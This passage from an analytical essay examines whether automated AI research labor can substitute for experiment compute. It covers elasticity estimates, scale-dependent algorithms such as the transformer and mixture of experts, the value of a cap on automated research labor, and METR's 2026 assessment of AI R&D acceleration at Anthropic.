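All this assumes that laboratories spend their money efficiently, which a commenter on Whitfill and Wu's study doubted. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its output 1.5 times, while doubling its chips would speed it up only 1.18 times. If so, Anthropic should spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on research compute, but he thought it spent only about a quarter as much on researchers as on research compute. OpenAI's reported figures put its ratio of researcher to research compute spending at 0.7, still far below 2.5.

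His guesses about output may be wrong, and a laboratory might have good reasons to buy more compute than its research needs right now. Chips can serve customers as well as researchers, a company may stockpile them for when AI does the research, and deals with cloud providers may not reflect market prices. Hiring costs more than wages because someone has to train and manage the new people. Whitfill and Wu accepted that such costs could bias their estimate of σ. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even imperfect budgets show what a company *believes* each input is worth.

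The budget is also changing quickly. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2026 commitments for all kinds of compute at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of their compute runs automated researchers, the figure most needed for a labor cap. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

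This shift makes it hard to repeat Whitfill and Wu's regression with newer data, because a laboratory now buys part of its labor in chips. An automated researcher that needs c/A units of compute costs c/A times as much as one unit of compute for experiments, regardless of what people earn. Researchers might still be able to estimate σ from how laboratories divide their chips between agents and experiments. If agents become cheaper to run, a growing share of research compute going to them would suggest that labor and experiments are substitutes, and a shrinking share would suggest that they are complements. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is consistent with substitutes. But the agents also became able to do more kinds of work during those months, and some of that work replaced people rather than experiments, so the increase was not only a response to price.

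### What very high pay reveals

Davidson took the very high pay of top researchers as a sign that labor is still scarce. That pay does count against the idea that laboratories already had more researchers than their chips could keep busy, because a laboratory wouldn't pay so much for another researcher if the ones it had were idle.

However, high pay shows only what one more good researcher is worth today. We can't infer σ from it, because σ determines how quickly that value would fall if a million automated researchers arrived. Rising pay is even compatible with strong complementarity, since a company with plenty of chips should pay more for researchers when chips are harder to substitute for them. If compute per researcher grows tenfold, the CES formula implies that a researcher's value relative to a unit of compute rises about threefold at σ = 2, tenfold at σ = 1 and a hundredfold at σ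 = 0.5.

The highest pay may reflect the quality of a researcher's judgment more than a need for more research labor. Someone whose judgment makes $4.5 billion of experiments 1% more productive is worth about $45 million a year to the laboratory. Because that value depends on the cost of the experiments, the same person would be worth far less to a company with few chips. Very high pay can therefore coexist with a shortage of compute. Such pay also supports the view that a cap matters more if it covers the AI systems with the best research taste.

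It's also hard to separate a researcher's contribution from the value of keeping that person away from a competitor. And past pay covers only labor that companies could hire. Another commenter on the study pointed out that a laboratory could hire more people, but could hardly hire people who thought ten times faster. Automated researchers may think that fast, and Whitfill and Wu's data include no researchers like that.

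### Measuring σ by experiment

Work from 2026 hasn't produced a better estimate. Tadepalli took his value of σ, 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy and let it vary between 0 and 0.83. In his simulations, knowing σ exactly would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. But his σ describes research tasks, not experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive.

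They propose that laboratories give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labor and experiment compute. Ho and Whitfill earlier suggested a simpler trial, in which a laboratory randomly assigns compute budgets to researchers and measures how much they improve the software. Randomization would remove the biggest problem with spending records, which is that the laboratory chooses both inputs for its own reasons. The natural outcome to measure is how much less compute each team's methods need to train a model to a given standard.

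Cunningham and colleagues consider such a trial expensive and suggest making it cheaper by using AI labor instead of human labor. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling an input is too small a change to reveal much about σ, though. With equal weights and a λ of 0.6 for duplicated effort, doubling labor speeds up algorithmic progress by 19% at σ = 0.5, 23% at σ = 1 and 25% at σ = 2. No manager could tell these speedups apart, and a trial with a few dozen teams probably wouldn't detect the difference either. The survey would still help estimate the weights, because it would show whether managers value researchers or compute more.

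A hundredfold increase in labor would be far more informative. It would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.5 at σ = 0.5, 4 at σ = 1 and 8 at σ = 2. A company can't hire a hundred people for every researcher in a trial, but it may be able to give some teams a hundred times as many agents. AI labor would therefore make the trial more useful as well as cheaper, provided the agents can do most of what researchers do. If they can only write code, a shortage of human judgment would limit progress and look like a shortage of compute in the results.

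A laboratory could also test a labor cap directly by taking agents away from some teams. A team cut to a quarter of its labor, with its compute unchanged, would keep 40% of its research effort at σ = 0.5 and 56% at σ = 2. The contrast is smaller than a hundredfold increase would give, but the result is close to what a regulator would want to know.

No laboratory has published such a trial. Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned to run randomized trials, but in September 2026 they and their co-authors still listed field experiments inside laboratories as future work. Such trials are expensive, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to withhold compute from its most promising teams to get a clean comparison. Teams in the same laboratory also share discoveries, so a team with few resources would benefit from the work of better-resourced teams, and the trial would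 understate the difference between them. An outside group could run the trial on small models, but as Ho and Whitfill acknowledged, testing whether the results hold at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run.

They also proposed training models at many sizes to see how well algorithms that work in small runs carry over to large ones. This would help show whether to count compute or near-frontier experiments, the choice Whitfill and Wu's two estimates depend on, though it wouldn't measure σ.

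## Whether useful discoveries need large experiments

Whitfill and Wu give two estimates of σ. Which one to believe depends on whether researchers can find and check a good idea in small models or need a near-frontier experiment before they can trust the result. The history of language models provides some evidence on this question.

### Methods that get better with scale

Some improvements save the same proportion of compute in small and large models, while others save a larger proportion as models grow. Researchers measure the saving with the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs three times as much compute as the new one to reach the same performance, the gain is 3. An algorithm is scale-dependent if its gain rises with the amount of compute.

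The most important example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It replaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one word at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the words at once during training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the same web text at several small sizes, up to about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

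They then fitted a curve to each kind of model, where C is training compute in arithmetic operations:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7·C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2·C^(−0.093)

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word. No model can get the loss below an estimated 1.9, because text is never fully predictable. The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. With these exponents, the transformer's gain over the LSTM rises about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

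A laboratory that tests at only one small scale can reject a method that would be better at a large one. Suppose a new method is 20% less efficient than the old one at 10^16 operations, but its efficiency relative to the old one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^22 operations, it would be 51 times as efficient as the old one.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) saw a mild version of this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, when they trained small copies of the language model GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They tested two changes to the attention mechanism that they had classified as dependent on compute. Sparse attention, in which each word draws on only some of the earlier words, made training about half as efficient in the smaller model (a gain of 0.52) but only slightly less efficient in the larger one (0.96). Multi-query attention, which saves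 memory when the finished model runs, had a gain of 0.67 in the smaller model and 0.93 in the larger one. Someone who tested only the smaller model would probably have dropped both changes.

But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the results are not fully consistent. The larger model with sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the unmodified one, which by Sanderson and colleagues' definition should mean a gain above 1. The changes they had classified as independent of compute helped less in the larger model. A combination of three of them had a gain of 3.5 at the smaller size and 1.8 at the larger.

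Sanderson and colleagues couldn't test mixture of experts, another major scale-dependent method, at these sizes. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks but uses only a few of them for each word, so it can have far more parameters without doing more computation per word. They estimated from published results that the method gives a gain of 7 to 11 in very large models. The idea goes back to 1991 and was already useful in smaller models by 2017, so nobody needed a frontier-scale experiment to think of it. Showing its full benefit did require large models, as well as a good deal of engineering to spread the subnetworks over many chips.

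### How much past progress depended on scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast algorithms had improved. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). Over the whole period, this amounts to about a 22,000-fold gain.

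Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced that gain by removing well-known improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Even after allowing for things they couldn't test, such as better data, the total gain at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

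Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, the switch to the transformer gave a 352-fold gain, a better rule for choosing model size gave 3.7-fold, and everything else gave 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, they calculated each change's share of the total from the logarithm of its gain. The transformer and the model-size rule, whose gains depend on scale, together account for 88%.

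In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, research fellow James Tillman used an earlier version of these figures to calculate that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of that slower progress would still have come from a single invention, the transformer.

These numbers are uncertain because they come from extending the curves roughly five orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs. Varying the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives a total gain from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better than theirs did.

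However, they treated mixture of experts as a constant gain of 2. Tillman cites *Towards Greater Leverage*, which estimated a gain of 7 at 10^22 operations, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which estimated a gain of 20 at 10^20. In both papers, the gain grows with compute. Just moving the factor of 2 into the scale-dependent group would raise that group's share from 88% to about 97%.

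Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which suggests faster progress at a modest scale. But they also cite Gundlach and colleagues for a rate of only 1.5-fold a year at small scale, against 2.5-fold at the frontier. The two small-scale rates may differ partly because training time falls when programmers make better use of their chips, even if the number of operations stays the same. Progress without growth in scale seems to have been slower than the headline rate, but far from negligible.

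The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on which older models the new ones are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A labor cap can't stop the growth relative to LSTMs, because a laboratory gets it from inventions it already has whenever it buys more compute. The cap can only slow the discovery and development of new methods.

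### How much compute past discoveries used

Experiments on small models may be enough to show that a method is worth pursuing, even if its full benefit appears only in large ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. All 36 were used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in the original paper.

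The paper that introduced the transformer used 4 × 10^19 operations on a machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Several of these do the same calculations more efficiently, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check the result, though they may still need many chips for a short time. For example, developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

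About half of the innovations could have been made with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute may slow it substantially.

Most of this conflict is only apparent, because the two analyses measure innovations differently. Barnett counts each innovation once and estimates how much compute its first demonstration used, whereas Gundlach and colleagues weight innovations by how much compute they save at large scale. The transformer is only one of Barnett's 36 innovations, but it accounts for 72% of the progress in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis. Researchers limited to eight chips could have invented it but would have missed most of its benefit. Sanderson and colleagues take a middle position,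 arguing that hardware limits would hold back the biggest advances without stopping the smaller ones.

There is still disagreement about whether researchers with little compute would recognize a good scale-dependent method. Gundlach and colleagues worry that they might not. The transformer was an easy case because, by Sanderson and colleagues' estimate, it matched earlier translation systems with 20 to 50 times less compute when it first appeared. But a list of successful innovations can't include methods that would have won at scale if researchers hadn't abandoned them after a disappointing small test, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

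Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. The failures may not have mattered much at first. A thousand failed ideas, each using as much compute as the transformer experiments, would have used 4 × 10^22 operations in total, less than 1% of a frontier training run in 2025. But the compute used to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost none. If that continues, the median will be about 10^24 operations in 2028, and a thousand failures of that size would use at least ten times as much compute as a frontier run did in 2025.

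Training runs have grown faster than published experiments, by a factor of four to five a year according to the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Published experiments have therefore become smaller relative to the frontier, which is evidence against the idea that discoveries need near-frontier experiments. But the trend may be partly an illusion, because many people who publish have no access to frontier compute, and the labs that have it keep much of their work secret.

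### Extrapolation from small runs

To predict how a new method will perform at larger scales, researchers can train models at several sizes rather than rely on a single small test. They tune the settings at each size and fit a curve, known as a scaling law, to the results. They then compare the new method's curve with the old one's.

In the earlier example of a method that starts out 20% worse, tests at 10^16 and 10^17 operations would show gains of 0.8 and 1.6. If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of 1.2 in either direction, the predicted gain at 10^22 operations would lie anywhere between about 7 and 380. That range is too wide for a good forecast, but it is enough to show that the method deserves a bigger test. Small runs are therefore more useful for choosing which methods to test at large scale than for replacing those tests.

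Useful experiments can also take very little compute. Gundlach and colleagues needed only three days on eight V100s, an old chip, for the final experiments that showed the transformer's lead over the LSTM growing, but they already knew which two designs to compare.

The best-known failure of extrapolation concerns how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) recommended putting most of any increase in compute (C) into the model, whose size would grow in proportion to C^0.73 while the data grew only as C^0.27. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that model size and data should grow about equally, a rule that became known as Chinchilla scaling.

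According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived, following Kaplan's rule wastes almost no compute at 10^19 operations. It uses 3.7 times as much compute as necessary at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and more than 40 times as much at 10^25. Someone who tested the rule only on small models would therefore not have noticed a problem.

Later researchers traced the mistake to three causes: the models were small, the count left out some of their parameters, and the warm-up period at the start of training was the same length for every model size. More careful work on the same small models could have corrected the last two and so prevented part of the extrapolation's failure.

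Poor tuning can mislead researchers too. Researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent, a simple training procedure, was inherently worse for transformers than the more elaborate Adam. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković et al., 2025) found that the gap nearly disappears with the right settings. Small tests can also make a method look too good. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited in Tillman's note for Forethought, reports that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

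Automated researchers could tune every candidate at every size, whereas people tend to do this only for their favorites. Tuning takes less compute than one might expect. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each size they tuned, in short runs that together used about a fifth as much data as a full run. AI systems could also check whether improvements still work when combined, and look for bookkeeping errors like the one in Kaplan's count. But they can't be sure that what they find in the largest test will hold in the final run.

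Whitfill and Wu's estimate makes labor and near-frontier experiments look like strong complements. Their extrapolation factor, x, doesn't affect this result if it is constant. But if automated researchers extrapolated better than people, x would grow with labor. A laboratory that learned to trust tests at a thousandth of full scale instead of a hundredth could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Its research effort would rise up to tenfold even at σ = 0, provided it had enough labor to run the extra experiments. A labor cap could prevent that gain, even though the formula with a constant x implies that additional labor is useless.

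### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

Suppose a laboratory has 300 units of compute for experiments and uses 900 for its final training run, so it has enough for a third of a full-scale experiment. Its algorithms then become twice as efficient. Whitfill and Wu assume that it still uses 900 units for the final run and gets a better model. A full-scale test of the next idea then also takes 900 units, so even with the better algorithms the laboratory has enough for only a third of one.

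A reader replying to their post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected, as Davidson does, that experiments on models of a given ability still take less and less compute. The laboratory can now train a model as good as last year's with 450 units instead of 900, so it has enough compute for two-thirds of such an experiment. After three doublings of efficiency, the same model takes 112.5 units, and the laboratory has enough compute for 2.7 of them. Smaller tests also take less compute in the same way. If ideas that work in models of a fixed ability still help the next generation, these lower compute requirements speed up discovery.

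Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about whether a useful test needs a model with a certain ability or one trained with a certain amount of compute. The benefits of mixture of experts depend on physical scale, so a model that matches the ability of last year's model with half the compute is probably a weaker test of the method. Other methods work only once a model has a particular skill, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed to test those.

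The reply also works best if algorithms improve as much in small models as in large ones. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues cite, five years of progress would cut the compute needed for a small experiment by a factor of about 7.6, and the compute needed for frontier training by a factor of about 98. Small experiments would then save much less than the headline rate of software progress suggests. If progress at GPT-2's level is more typical, their savings would be close to the frontier rate.

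Participants in the same discussion worked out what happens when the software for experiments and the software for automated labor improve separately. If experiments and labor are complements, the slower one holds back the other. With Davidson and Houlden's median values (φ = 0.75 and λ = 0.6), growth can run away if both kinds of software follow the same rule, but not if φ for experiments is below 0.4, which would mean that improvements there get harder to find much more quickly. The two could easily differ, since experiments mostly involve training models, while automated research labor mostly involves running them. The difference might narrow if more experiments consisted of running models to produce data.

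### A labor cap while compute keeps growing

In his note for Forethought, Tillman argues that algorithmic progress will be hard to hold back while training runs keep growing, because good scale-dependent methods become easier to spot. Suppose nobody had invented the transformer. At the scale of 2026, he suggests, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, while a good one would be 1,000 times as efficient. Noticing its value would take much less judgment than it did in 2017. More compute would also open up methods that don't help at all at smaller scales. If training runs stopped growing, less progress would come from algorithms, so there would be less need to restrict research.

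This is a serious problem for a cap on labor alone, because it implies that the remaining researchers can find important methods with less skill and fewer attempts. But someone still has to think of each method and try it, and researchers under a cap try fewer ideas. Tillman's argument is therefore more convincing evidence that researchers would eventually find a method than that they would find it soon, and the purpose of a cap is to gain time. A drawback of the delay is that progress might come in bigger jumps, because a method worth a factor of 3 today might be worth a factor of 100 if someone discovers it later, at a larger scale.

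Tillman thinks scale-dependence could make a software intelligence explosion either less or more likely. If compute had stayed constant in the past, algorithms would have improved more slowly, which suggests that they would also improve more slowly during an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. However, an explosion that began after compute had grown further would happen at a scale nobody had explored, where there might be much more to find.

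He and Davidson returned to the question in November in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode. They discussed how automated researchers with small experiment budgets would fare if breakthroughs such as the transformer pay off only at large scale. Davidson thought two other possible obstacles, a shortage of data and AI that excels in the laboratory but not in the real world, would not stop an intelligence explosion.

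Tillman doubted one estimate of how efficient AI could become. The estimate extrapolates Chinchilla scaling to the point where the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. This extrapolation goes much further than the one that misled Kaplan and colleagues. AI companies hold the data that would settle these questions, and the two also discussed the case for making it public.

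### Training after pretraining

The studies of past algorithms mostly concern pretraining, but much of the recent progress has come from later stages, most importantly reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and Berg's estimate, in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), that the move to models trained to reason at length was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute.

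There is little evidence on how large the experiments behind such advances need to be. Barnett suggested that they might need less compute, because the later stages of training used much less than pretraining, but he warned that this could change as spending on reinforcement learning grew. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

Tillman suspects that reinforcement learning is scale-dependent, because a model needs some successes to learn from. Suppose three models each get 16 attempts at every problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would solve only about 1 problem in 600. One that succeeds once in 100 attempts would solve about 15% of problems, and one that succeeds once in four would solve 99%. A method tested on the weakest model would appear useless however good it was. Tillman also cites reports that reinforcement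 learning stops helping small models much earlier than large ones. He considers this suggestive rather than conclusive, partly because the training's main benefit is probably how well it carries over to unfamiliar problems, and nobody has proposed a clear way to measure that.

If he is right, researchers can't develop these methods on tiny models. The model needs enough ability to succeed sometimes, but better pretraining provides that ability with less compute. A laboratory can also start many experiments from one pretrained model. Reinforcement learning research may therefore require fairly capable models and still need less compute as software improves, in the way the forum reader described.

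Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where verifying results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster or perform better. They expect it to help less with new architectures, which take many resources to verify. The easily verified improvements may run out sooner, because a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Automated researchers could then produce a spurt of progress that slows when the remaining improvements require large experiments. A cap on automated research labor would have its greatest effect during the spurt.

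## What laboratories that use AI in their own research show

Laboratories' past spending and inventions date from years when people did almost all of the research. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added a lot of automated labor within months, so their recent progress might show how much extra labor can do when chips are scarce. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to see whether AI was speeding up its research.

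### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff members. It also saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

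METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method.

METR's figure also depends on models that the public hasn't seen. Anthropic had reported 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that progress had jumped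 once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its usual pace.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. This judgment covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

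Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR had two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. So far, AI has mostly sped up research by assisting people, and it can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

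Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

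On the same day, METR also published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the report Anthropic had issued in August. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's article *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

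### The missing figure for experiment compute

Training compute did not start growing faster, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether experiment compute did. thezvi's account of the data METR could see lists training compute and spending on AI agents, but not experiment compute. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate compute, but it gives Anthropic's own figures for only a single point in time, which can't show growth.

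A figure for Anthropic's experiment compute would test the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, under which progress should not have accelerated. This version assumes that only near-frontier experiments count, that labor can't replace them, and that laboratories already have all the labor these experiments need. Anthropic's training runs kept growing at their usual rate, so under these assumptions its progress could have doubled in speed only if experiment compute grew faster than usual or researchers learned to extrapolate better from small runs. If neither happened, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, unless Anthropic had a lucky year.

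METR saw no evidence that a lack of experiment compute, training compute, data or new algorithms would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Even if METR is right, the finding is only weak evidence about σ. A laboratory that can get enough chips to test all its researchers' ideas has no shortage of experiments, even if labor is a very poor substitute for them, but it might slow down at once if it could no longer get the chips.

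Three weeks later, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase its experiment compute, which he calls R&D compute. He used a formula that Ryan Greenblatt had proposed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

software progress = labor^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

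This is the CES formula at σ = 1 with a weight of 0.45 on compute. If AI doubles the work that researchers get done, an additional chip becomes 46% more valuable because there are more ideas to test on it. A laboratory that can get more chips at a constant price will therefore add them until its experiment compute has also doubled. Software progress then doubles, with 55% of the gain due to labor and 45% due to compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that Tadepalli applied this split to METR's 80%, which reduces AI's share of the acceleration to 44% and attributes 36% to compute.

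One Anthropic researcher told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Another credited AI with letting people try many more experiments at once, which takes more chips unless each experiment is smaller. Anthropic could probably afford more chips, since Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year.

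Still, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would have done. If chips get more expensive as a laboratory uses more of them, it will add fewer. If the cost of one more unit rose 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute, then by the same formula a laboratory whose labor doubled would add only about 23% more compute, and labor would account for about 80% of the gain. Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips to experiments. But delay alone would bring labor's share to 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this implausible because he thinks frontier laboratories reconsider their use of compute every month.

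He concludes that his result favors regulations that restrict experiment compute. Its implications for a labor cap are less clear. On a scale where Anthropic's old pace is 1, its present pace is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would progress at about 1.2 without AI, which is 38% slower than now. If AI accounts for only 44% and Anthropic would have run the extra experiments anyway, it would progress at about 1.5 without AI, or 21% slower.

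But in Tadepalli's account, Anthropic increased its experiment compute because AI had made experiments more valuable. A labor cap would have removed that incentive, and much of the extra compute would then have gone elsewhere. The loss would have been close to 38% after all. His argument is a good reason to expect a cap on experiment compute to work, but it doesn't show that a labor cap would fail.

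Greenblatt's formula also gives a rough idea of what a modest labor cap would do now. Halving the labor would slow software progress by 32%, and halving the experiment compute would slow it by 27%. He isn't sure of the exponents and thinks the one on labor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, which would put the slowdown from halving labor between 19% and 38%.

### Why the figures don't reveal σ

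Anthropic's figures can be used to estimate σ, but only with several assumptions. In October, its staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as they would have been without AI. One calculation assumes that labor therefore rose 12-fold, that experiment compute stayed the same, and that the two have equal weights. If research effort rose 1.9-fold, in line with the pace of progress, the CES formula gives a σ of about 0.5.

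However, software is only part of progress. If growth in training compute accounted for half of the old pace and continued as before, the software half must have sped up 2.8-fold to bring the total to 1.9 times the old pace. The same formula then gives a σ of about 0.8, at which unlimited labor could raise research effort more than tenfold, rather than only about doubling it as at the earlier value.

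The result is even more sensitive to how much labor really grew:

| Growth in labor | σ if effort rose 1.9-fold | σ if effort rose 2.8-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4-fold | 0.8 | impossible |
| 2.8-fold | perfect substitutes | impossible |

Some combinations are impossible because, when labor and compute have equal weights, effort can't grow by more than the average of their growth factors. If labor grows fourfold and the chips stay the same, effort can grow at most 2.5-fold.

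The estimate of σ depends as much on other assumptions. If compute has three-quarters of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill's estimate of research spending suggests, a 12-fold increase in labor and a 1.9-fold increase in effort imply a σ just above 1 instead of 0.5. Accounting for duplicated work also raises the estimate. If λ is 0.6, effort must have risen 2.9-fold for progress to speed up 1.9-fold, which implies a σ of 0.8. With the same λ, a 2.8-fold speed-up of software progress requires a 5.6-fold rise in effort, which implies a σ of about 3.

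All these calculations also hold experiment compute fixed. In a July note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa wrote that compute was tripling every year. If Anthropic's experiment compute tripled while its labor grew 12-fold, effort should have risen at least threefold at any σ, which is more than either figure in the table. Some of that growth would only have made up for improvements getting harder to find, and estimating σ from the rest would require knowing how much.

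### How much more work the researchers do

The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on the company's Slack chat. According to Infobae, METR considered them very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

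People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's researchers have more experience with AI and use much stronger models, so AI probably doesn't slow them down, but their estimates of how much it helps could still be far off.

Even accurate estimates of "productivity uplift" depend on how the term is defined, and Redwood Research distinguishes several meanings. A company might be 12 times slower if it had to do all of last week's work without AI, but that doesn't mean AI is worth as much as employees who do everything 12 times as fast. People use AI for tasks they would never have done by hand because the results weren't worth the effort, such as building a web page to follow an experiment they could have checked in a minute. The CES formula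 requires a measure of useful labor, so it shouldn't count such tasks as all the hours a person would have needed to do them.

The polls also don't cover the same period that METR measured. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in March, about sixfold with Mythos 5, and about twelvefold in October with the best internal model. The index covers a whole year, and a model that finished training in July can't have benefited from researchers' gains in October. Even if every answer was accurate, the average gain in labor over the year must have been much less than twelvefold, though nobody has published a proper average.

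A different estimate comes from Anthropic, where each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half, the Cobb-Douglas formula in Kwa's note for METR implies that output per person rises 2.8-fold. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5-fold, because AI may write longer programs to do the same job and some of the additional code is barely useful.

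This estimate hardly depends on how well coding and other research work substitute for each other. Researchers' output rises by a factor of about 2.8 to 2.9 for any elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 2. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers shift time away from coding, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code, and this frees a lot of time for other work. If they are good substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. This elasticity is between kinds of labor, so we can't infer from it whether labor can replace experiments.

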